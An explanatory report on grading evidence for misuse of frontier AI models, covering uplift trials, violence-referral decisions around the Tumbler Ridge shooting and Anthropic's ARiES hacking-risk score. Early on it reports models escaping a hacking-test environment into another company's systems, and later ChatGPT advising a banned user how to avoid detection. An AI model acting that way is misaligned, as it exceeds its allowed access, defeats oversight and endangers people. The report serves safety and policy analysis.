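# Indicators of dangerous misuse of frontier AI models and how to grade the evidence for them

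## What is being judged, and for which decision

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude models and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for parameters or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

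Misuse means a person or group using a frontier AI model to cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, includes cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale disinformation, violent crime, fraud and sexual abuse imagery in this category. Harm that a model does on its own is a separate problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the incident to distinguish a model obediently helping a criminal from a model breaking rules when no criminal is involved.

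Staff at AI companies, government institutes and police forces have to decide, usually on partial evidence, whether a use of an AI model is dangerous. They rely on indicators, which are observable signs that dangerous misuse is more or less likely. An indicator can be useful for one decision and useless for another. Dark clouds help someone decide whether to take an umbrella, but a farmer deciding whether to dig a reservoir needs thirty years of rainfall records. People easily overlook this with misuse indicators because they use the word "risk" for both a sentence typed into a chatbot and the chatbot itself.

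### Requests, accounts, models and trends

| What is judged | Decision it serves | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | Answer, answer in part, or refuse | The user gives hurting someone as the purpose |
| An account or group | Ban, or refer to the police | Repeated efforts to hide what the work is for |
| A model | Add safeguards or restrict release | Novices do better on a dangerous task with the model than without it |
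| A trend across many cases | Change policy or detection | A growing share of banned accounts falls in the higher risk tiers |

A model usually has to answer a request without knowing who sent it. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and Claude can probably answer. A demand for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home calls for more hesitation, because the wording itself points towards harm. The reply is a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send those words, so a refusal need not imply suspicion of the person asking. Under the guidance, Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer, and may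 grant others even if most senders intend harm, because the harm they could do is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Sometimes the wording does reveal the sender's intent. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he claims to have been joking.

Judging an account means looking for patterns across conversations, because one message may seem harmless where the broader pattern is worrying. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives this reason and describes the review process. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged material in context, then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, and it notifies the police where it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.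 A report of this kind, which a company makes to an authority on its own initiative, is a referral. An account-level indicator is something in what one user or group asks, does or reveals. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, gives two examples, getting round controls that block certain regions and disguising the purpose of research. The unit being judged can also be larger than one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats several operators with separate tools as one extortion operation, because their methods and aims matched.

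A decision about a whole model affects everyone who uses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such decisions should work. A company picks a "key risk indicator", a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and links it to a measure of how well its safeguards perform. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they cannot, the company pauses development or deployment. In practice, decisions are less clear-cut. Anthropic kept lighter biology safeguards on earlier models, aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. For current models, according to a passage from its report that WDBO carried in September 2026, "the evidence is no longer certain", and the company now restricts a wide range of biology queries, whether or not the user has done anything suspicious. It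 acted because it had lost a reason for reassurance. That is a lower standard than proof of danger, but it is defensible when the possible harm is a pandemic.

People who write policy and tune detection systems use trends in misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. On ARiES, the company's own risk score, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic has since extended its detection to techniques associated with high scores. The rise may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues concede. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages describe well-documented banned accounts and don't show how common malicious hacking is among users in general.

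An indicator that is sound for one of these units can be worthless for another. If a model beats human experts on a biology test, that is a reason to examine the model's safeguards closely. It isn't evidence that a particular user is dangerous, because the student, the vaccine researcher and the would-be poisoner are all using a model with the same score. The score is relevant to how much damage a dangerous user might do, which matters once there is some other reason to think the user dangerous. Similarly, when a man writes that he wants to release a pathogen, investigators have a reason to look at him but no evidence about whether the model could help him do it.

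### Intent, capability and what the model adds

Indicators also differ in the question they help to answer: whether the person intends harm, whether they can carry it out, or how much the model adds. An assessor may have good evidence on one of these questions and none on the others.

Intent without ability is common. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, since wanting to kill many people takes no special knowledge. Ability without intent also occurs. Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an inexperienced user, playing with a coding tool, accidentally creates a working exploit that could spread from machine to machine. It would be a mistake to ban that user as a criminal or to ignore what the model had produced.

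Something is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so a request for it does not by itself reveal the requester's intent. A crowbar is a simple example. Anthropic's guidance for Claude gives a harder one, a question about the tactics that predators use on children, which might come from a predator or from a worried parent. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company as writing that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'" about their research. An innocent explanation is therefore weaker evidence of innocence in biology than in a field where harmful work looks different from ordinary work.

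Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them. It depends on the person, so an assessment of how dangerous a model is should specify who would be using it. Satellite navigation, for example, gives a visitor to a city a lot of uplift and a local taxi driver very little. CSIS illustrates this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment. AI can supply some missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment leaves a person without centrifuges far from a bomb, but it may bring a state with a civilian nuclear programme closer to one.

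Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure this. They would have some people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, have others attempt it with the model as well, and run the model alone to see whether the people contribute anything. The uplift ratio is

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

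A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people with the model succeeded five times as often. If people cannot do the task without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. A small control group can set off this flag by chance, if nobody in it happens to succeed but a larger group would have produced a few successes. The ratio is easy to understand, but it should be reported with both success rates, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5 and are different findings for most decisions.

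High scores on a fixed set of test questions do not measure uplift, because such tests involve no human user and no comparison with a search engine. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful answers out of a model, usually lacks the comparison too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials each rest on a different assumption about who the attacker is. It cites a March 2026 trial that compared novices with access to several frontier models to novices with internet search only, on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Such a trial provides evidence about how novices perform on knowledge tasks. Trained virologists might gain more or less, and so might the same novices working in a laboratory.

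*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the term implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Anthropic's threat report applies the term to real operations, as an estimate of how much more harm an attacker did with AI than he would have done without it. Investigators making that estimate have no control group, so they have to judge what would have happened without AI. Their figure deserves less confidence than one from a well-run trial, though it has the advantage of concerning actual attackers.

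Uplift can also make older indicators less reliable. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a clue to who was behind a hacking operation. Anthropic now considers it unreliable for that purpose, because individuals with AI tools can run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team.

### Terms for weighing an indicator

A risk factor is a characteristic associated with a higher rate of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often, though the lighters don't cause it. A warning behaviour is a recent act or change in conduct that suggests movement towards an attack. By analogy, being nineteen is a risk factor for a car crash, while drifting across lanes is a warning behaviour. The distinction affects how soon to act, because a warning behaviour can require an immediate response, while a risk factor may be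 present for decades.

Strength measures how well an indicator separates dangerous from harmless cases and how well designed the supporting studies are. A thermometer, for example, is a stronger indicator of fever than a hand on the forehead. Consistency measures how far independent studies, datasets and settings agree about the indicator. Three mechanics finding the same fault in a car is much stronger evidence if they examined it separately than if two of them had read the first one's notes.

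The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous before anyone considers an indicator, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the indicator appears in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. A smoke alarm shows how they work together. Say that it sounds on 90% of evenings with a fire and on 3% of evenings without one, when somebody burns the toast. Its likelihood ratio is 90/3, or 30, which is respectable. Say also that fires break out on one evening in 10,000. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

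1 to 9,999, times 30, is about 1 to 333.

Suppose a smoke alarm detects 9 of the 10 fires that occur over 100,000 evenings, but also gives about 3,000 false alarms. It is still worth having, because checking the kitchen takes little effort, but nobody would want it to call the fire brigade automatically. An AI company has the same problem if dangerous users are rare. An indicator may be strong enough to justify a second look from a reviewer but far too weak to justify calling the police.

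Estimating a likelihood ratio also requires data on harmless cases, which much of the published material lacks. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts they studied had used the model for techniques that help an attacker avoid detection. Security professionals test the same techniques as part of their work, so a reader cannot tell whether the likelihood ratio is 50 or 2 without knowing what share of harmless accounts show this activity.

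### No agreed list

As of October 2026, there appears to be no agreed list of misuse indicators that grades each one by the evidence behind it. Companies have internal criteria, but OpenAI, for example, mentions "structured criteria" for its most serious cases without publishing them. There are also scoring schemes such as ARiES, which one company built on its own data. The World Internet Conference applies 22 indicators, but they rate how ready countries are to govern AI, not users or models. In the United States, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a second draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until March 2025.

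Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model may be able to do before stronger safeguards apply, and these come closest to a public rule. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the threshold rested on a word like "severe" with no measurable condition. An outsider cannot tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. The scores rate written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its document. Violence risk assessment, nuclear inspection and banking have methods for turning loose signs into structured judgements, and parts of those methods may transfer.

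## Signs that a user may be planning violence

Most of what the public knows about how AI companies look for violent users concerns OpenAI. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user whose account the company had banned eight months earlier killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since outlined its process, and leaks and lawsuits have supplied some of the missing details. No company appears to have published the full list of signs its reviewers use, but policy pages, press reports and a letter to a Canadian minister reveal a good part of it.

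### The signs themselves

Stated intent is the most direct sign. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI sends conversations in which users express an intention to harm others to human reviewers. But such statements are easy to misread, because people say they could kill their boss without meaning it, and chatbot users write a lot of fiction. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one.

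A threat is more specific when it includes a target, a means and a time. If a user names a school, says he has a gun and mentions Friday, the police can check all three details. The absence of such details is less informative, since a person may have decided on all three without typing any of them into a chatbot.

Barez thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across several sessions. OpenAI also has its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. One violent story is weak evidence, but most people would worry about thirty whose setting gradually moved from an invented town to the user's own. A reviewer has to read a lot of what someone has written in private to see such a pattern, so looking for this sign intrudes on privacy more than looking for the others.

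Threat assessors, the psychologists and police officers who try to identify attackers before they act, use "fixation" to mean a preoccupation that crowds out the rest of someone's life. Fixation is one of the warning behaviours in TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing lone attackers. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she sees "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look to a chatbot for validation and can also get a plan of action from it within minutes.

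OpenAI now acts on signs of fixation on violence without necessarily involving the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes safeguards announced in October. ChatGPT can end a chat that shows these signs, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past attacks and attackers. That limit applies to everybody, whatever their reason for asking, so it implies no suspicion of the person asking. An interest in past attackers is probably a weak sign by itself, because students, journalists and frightened parents share it. OpenAI does not appear to have said how much it counts towards a referral.

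Some users come back after a ban. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company tries to detect people who open a new account after losing one for violent activity. Returning shows persistence, though many of those who return presumably want help with ordinary tasks such as homework. Following up takes little work if the company recognises the person, because it already has a record of what they did before.

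### From automated flag to police report

At OpenAI, an automated flag leads to human review and, in a few cases, to a deeper investigation and a referral. The flags come from classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material. Reviewers have only limited access to the user's information. If they ban someone, the ban may extend to that person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

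In the deeper investigation, staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A referral requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so most bans for violence do not lead to one.

OpenAI has not published its criteria, the thresholds at which its software raises a flag, or the number of accounts that reach each stage. It also has not defined "imminent", which could mean tonight or this school term. It is unclear who has the final say. In 2025 it seems to have been senior managers, who turned down a referral that some of their staff wanted. An outsider who had read a full conversation could not predict the result of OpenAI's test.

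### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the people now suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended a referral. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. O'Leary later explained that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

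It is uncertain how specific the user had been by then. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September 2026 magazine article that said the ban followed talk of attacking a famous real shopping mall. If so, the user had discussed a specific target, though not the one eventually attacked. Outside ChatGPT, the user had reportedly simulated a mall shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and the local police already knew of other worrying behaviour but had heard nothing from OpenAI.

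The user then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public. The same magazine reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. A lack of flags on the second account would therefore have been poor evidence that she had lost interest in violence.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it had banned in June.

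In their November motion to dismiss 41 lawsuits, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that her use had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. They also pointed out that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The fall in use is ambiguous, because someone who has moved from talking to preparing may also have less to say to a chatbot. The lack of any mention of the school helps OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen this attack, but it also shows that waiting for a user to name the place can mean missing an attack.

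The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs may provide better evidence. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province her chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a Californian judge ordered the logs made public with narrow redactions, and Global News gives 8 December as the release date. Before that release, almost every public claim about what she wrote came from OpenAI, its opponents in court or the press.

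### When a plan no longer has to be spelled out

Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The risk must still be imminent and credible, so the change concerns what counts as evidence of that risk. Without specific evidence of planning, such as a map or a date, reviewers might still infer risk from signs such as despair, access to weapons and months of escalating fantasies. The formal wording may have changed less than the practice. The Decoder quotes the 2025 threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which does not mention planning either.

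Reviewers working this way should catch more people who keep their plans to themselves. They will also refer more novelists, role-players and angry teenagers, because the details they used to look for distinguished many of those users from attackers. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a conversation contains three listed items, but they are more likely to disagree about whether someone's despair has become dangerous. OpenAI has published nothing on how often its reviewers disagree about this. If the user has given no date, reviewers also need other evidence that the risk is imminent, perhaps a sudden change in behaviour, but OpenAI has not said what that evidence is.

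O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account deserves only modest weight. OpenAI's staff made that judgement knowing how the case had ended, and a rule that catches a case its designers already knew about may still miss the next one. She also dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so the revision probably began before the attack. She does not say whether OpenAI re-reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. If it did not, the new criteria could not have helped in Tumbler Ridge.

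### Three other cases

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff met to review about ten cases and settle their criteria, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Mint, an Indian newspaper. In one case, OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. In another, a Texas teenager spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school. He uploaded a map of the building, pictures of himself with a gun, and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. Some staff wanted to refer him to the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Employees know of no violence by him since.

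The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and injured six. Mother Jones, drawing on chat logs that a Tallahassee television station obtained, reports that the accused man had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to operate his gun. A process that involves a human reviewer is unlikely to stop an attack in three minutes, so any useful warning would have had to come from the earlier questions, each of which has an ordinary explanation when read alone.

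| Case | Reported signs | Referred beforehand? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Days of gun violence scenarios, reportedly with a real mall as target | No, banned | Eight people killed eight months later |
| Tennessee | Apparent planning of a school shooting | Yes | No attack reported |
| Texas | Detailed role-play about his own school, with photographs and a map | No | No violence known to employees |
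| Florida State University | Suicidal thoughts, questions about school shooters and busy hours | None reported | Two people killed, six injured |

The Texas teenager showed more of the listed signs than the Tumbler Ridge attacker. He had a target and apparently a weapon, and he returned to the subject repeatedly. He is not known to have committed any violence, which is enough to refute any claim that these signs always lead to it. But this is weak evidence that he was harmless, because only about a year has passed and the people reporting it had no particular means of following him. The Tennessee case is even harder to learn from. The police intervened and no attack happened, so nobody can tell whether they prevented a shooting or frightened a boy who would never have hurt anyone.

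Cases like these cannot yield a likelihood ratio. Even if both attackers in the table had shown a certain sign, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate among attackers would run from about 16% to 100%. The ratio also depends on the sign's rate among harmless users whose accounts reach a reviewer, which is unknown. The cases are compatible with every attacker and 1% of these harmless users showing the sign, which would give a likelihood ratio of 100. They are also compatible with 16% of attackers and half of these harmless users showing it, which would give a ratio of about 0.3 and make the sign mildly reassuring.

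Even that calculation makes the data look stronger than they are, because it treats the two attackers as a random sample. Reporters and lawyers found these cases because people died or because employees were upset enough to leak them. Attackers who never used a chatbot, or who used one only for schoolwork, are missing. A question about when a building is busy also looks more suspicious to someone who knows what happened there. The cases do show that a warning can come eight months or three minutes before an attack, and that a ban does not end a user's access. Those facts are useful for designing a process, but they are little help in deciding how much weight to give any one sign.

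### How many users companies report

OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year at the time of the 2025 meeting, according to Mint's summary. The company reported over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of more than 800 a year, which is over 26 times the top of the earlier range. Looser criteria probably explain part of the increase, and more users, better detection and fear of lawsuits could explain some of it too. The two figures also may not count the same things, since one comes from unnamed employees and the other from a company blog post.

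OpenAI says its referrals to law enforcement are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures from earlier quarters for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

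His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious gap, because the replies would help show whether he and ChatGPT were writing a story. Reviewers read both sides of a conversation for this reason, and a referral should include both.

For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Neither figure measures violence referrals, because governments initiate the emergency requests and the exploitation reports cover material that US law requires companies to report. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, which may include more on referrals.

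Anthropic has published less about how it handles such cases, and the press seems to have reported only one of its referrals. Business Today reports that in autumn 2026, Claude's safety systems flagged something a woman in Florida had written. A human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it to the police, who detained her at home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence. The Florida statute covers threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person view them, so a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies.

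Anthropic says it may share a user's information in an emergency if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Its standard is whether disclosure is necessary, while OpenAI's is how imminent and credible the risk is. A threat that the police already knew about might therefore meet OpenAI's standard but not Anthropic's. One case isn't enough to tell whether the companies differ in practice.

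### The dispute over the threshold

At the 2025 meeting, OpenAI's investigators pushed for far more referrals. The legal team, reportedly echoing the views of chief executive Sam Altman, wanted to give users more privacy. An unnecessary police visit is bad but a school shooting is much worse, which favors the investigators' position. That difference alone doesn't justify more referrals, because there may be a great many unnecessary visits for every shooting prevented.

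A better argument for a lower threshold is that nobody holds all the evidence. OpenAI had the gun violence scenarios, and the police in Tumbler Ridge had their own concerns. Perhaps neither had enough to act on, but a referral would have let someone look at both. On this view, a company needs only enough suspicion to pass information on, and the police can require more before they visit the user. Several threat assessors also told Mother Jones that chatbots speed up violent thinking and planning. If they are right, waiting for firmer evidence has become riskier. Their view comes from confidential cases that outsiders can't examine, and one cautioned that a shooter's motives usually have many sources.

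Those who favour a higher threshold doubt that the police will be so careful. OpenAI has cited the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced, and the Brazilian farmer spent nearly two months in custody. TechCentral.ie reports other objections. Jenin Younes, a civil rights attorney, argues that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased software could flag minority groups disproportionately. She adds that therapists have a duty to warn potential victims, but they are licensed and trained to assess threats, and AI companies are not. People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they fear that the police will hear about it, and some of them would be better off talking to a chatbot than to nobody.

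The right threshold for reporting a user to the police depends heavily on how the police respond. A company can reasonably report on fairly thin evidence if a trained officer will call a parent and check whether there is a gun in the house, but it needs much more evidence if armed officers will turn up. Figures on how police forces have responded to the 200 or so referrals would help settle where to set the threshold, but neither OpenAI nor the police have released any. Some people propose that independent bodies write the reporting rules and assess threats while keeping users anonymous. This would at least take the decision away from a company that faces lawsuits for reporting too little.

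### What the law requires

Existing law gives little guidance on when a chatbot company must go to the police. In the United States, courts have not clearly extended the duty to warn to AI companies. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told TechCentral.ie that a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI similarly argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and it also argues that the First Amendment protects the conversations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

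The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill would not require chatbot operators to notify the police. They would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The bill would also let the government add emergency measures by regulation, which might later include a duty to report.

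The disclosure rule contains something close to a threshold, since it covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because suspicion of a risk is enough and the harm need not be imminent. If Parliament turned this wording into a duty to report, the Texas teenager would probably have to be reported, and so would many people who are no danger to anyone.

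The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to act as intermediaries for the police. That incentive is plausible, though the bill as introduced sets no penalty for deciding against a referral.

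British Columbia's former attorney general Niki Sharma also wants Ottawa to change the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). Pollak's *Ottawa's online bill would regulate U.S. platforms* reports that the bill was still before a Commons committee in early December 2026, and that the minister responsible had said he would consider "reasonable" amendments. Until Parliament passes a stricter law, OpenAI and Anthropic will largely decide for themselves when to call the Canadian police.

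## Signs of dangerous hacking and influence operations

Far more data exists on malicious hacking than on planned violence, mostly from the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Anthropic summarized what each account had done, and the researchers matched the summarized activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations over one year. They also scored each account for risk, so they could check which signs went with a high score.

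### How ARiES scores an account

ARiES stands for AI Risk Enablement Score. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

| Part | Points | What feeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement |

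Claude grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and tool use, based on how much expertise the work requires, how capable the operator seems, and whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf. In ARiES, "vulnerability" covers what the model can contribute and how the user reaches it, whereas in ordinary security work it means a weakness in the target. Coding agents and the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, get the most interface points because they can automate actions.

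ARiES, the scoring system from Guru and colleagues, adds points for threat, vulnerability and impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the three, because an attack will fail if any one is missing. A user who plainly wants to attack someone and has built working malware with Claude, but has no known victim, might get 30 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact. The account would score 58 by addition and zero by multiplication, yet a company would want to catch this user before there is any impact. ARiES therefore measures how concerning a case is, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

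A single ARiES total also hides differences that affect how to respond. A novice who unintentionally builds a dangerous program might score 5, 30 and 15 on the three parts, while a determined criminal who gets little help from the model might score 33, 10 and 7, for the same total of 50. The criminal should probably lose the account, but the novice's case is mainly a reason to fix the model's safeguards. Bayesian networks, which link causes to outcomes through probabilities, partly avoid this problem. With ARiES, a reviewer needs to see the three parts as well as the total.

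### Which signs went with a high score

The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Most users, about 69%, were at the earlier stage of developing tools, mainly malware, and this was about as common among the lowest-scoring accounts as among the highest. Guru and colleagues conclude that the important step is moving from preparing an attack to working inside someone's network. This is plausible, because many people write suspicious code that never leaves their own computer.

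Signs that investigators have traditionally relied on correlated only weakly with accounts' scores. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at r = 0.28, and the number of techniques correlated with the whole score at r = 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill shares about 8% of its variation with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques shares about 7% with the whole score.

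Accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is surprising because the interface contributes points to the score. It may contribute very few, or the chat-only accounts may have scored higher on other factors. The comparison may also have been too small to reveal a modest gap, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

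Lateral movement may not be as far ahead of these signs as it appears. The evidence for it is a difference between averages, while the evidence for skill and number of techniques is a correlation, and the two are hard to compare by eye. The difference can be converted. The 54 accounts scored 10.5 points higher on average than accounts without lateral movement, so

r = 10.5 × √(0.065 × 0.935) / SD, or about 2.6 / SD,

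where 0.065 is the share of accounts with lateral movement and SD is the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 12 points, r would be about 0.22, which is lower than for the number of techniques. Lateral movement would come out ahead only if the standard deviation were below about 9.6. It is informative about the few accounts that show it, but a reviewer also has to rank the other 778.

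### Weaknesses of the ARiES findings

Anthropic had already banned every account in the study, which can distort the correlations. Anthropic may ban an account because its user is skilled or because something else about it is alarming, while an account with neither feature tends to escape notice. Banned accounts with less skilled users therefore tend to have other alarming features, which weakens the link between skill and the other signs in the study. Skill could be a better sign among all users than it is among banned ones.

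There is also no harmless comparison group. Several techniques for working inside a compromised network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole set. Because the whole set consists of bad accounts, these figures are not likelihood ratios for distinguishing misuse from harmless use. Some also rest on very few cases. The use of remote services, for example, appeared in fewer than 12 accounts.

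Anthropic may already have the comparison group it needs in its Cyber Verification Program, which allows security professionals to continue work that could serve either attack or defence. If graders scored a sample of those accounts without knowing they belonged to the program, Anthropic could see how often legitimate professionals score 56 or higher.

A more basic problem is that the study uses the ARiES score itself as the outcome. To show that a high score means danger, Anthropic would have to compare scores with something outside ARiES, such as money stolen or systems damaged. Guru and colleagues also say lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. If that means lateral movement raises the ARiES score, the main finding partly follows from how the score is calculated.

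Claude's role as a grader seems to matter less. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the ranking of accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six kept their order. The ranking could still be wrong, though, and classifiers supply part of the impact score. ARiES is a sensible way to choose which accounts to investigate first, but these data can't show how likely a high-scoring user is to cause harm.

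### GTG-1002 and orchestration

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a spying campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Several low-risk accounts used more, so ranking accounts by number of techniques would have placed them above GTG-1002.

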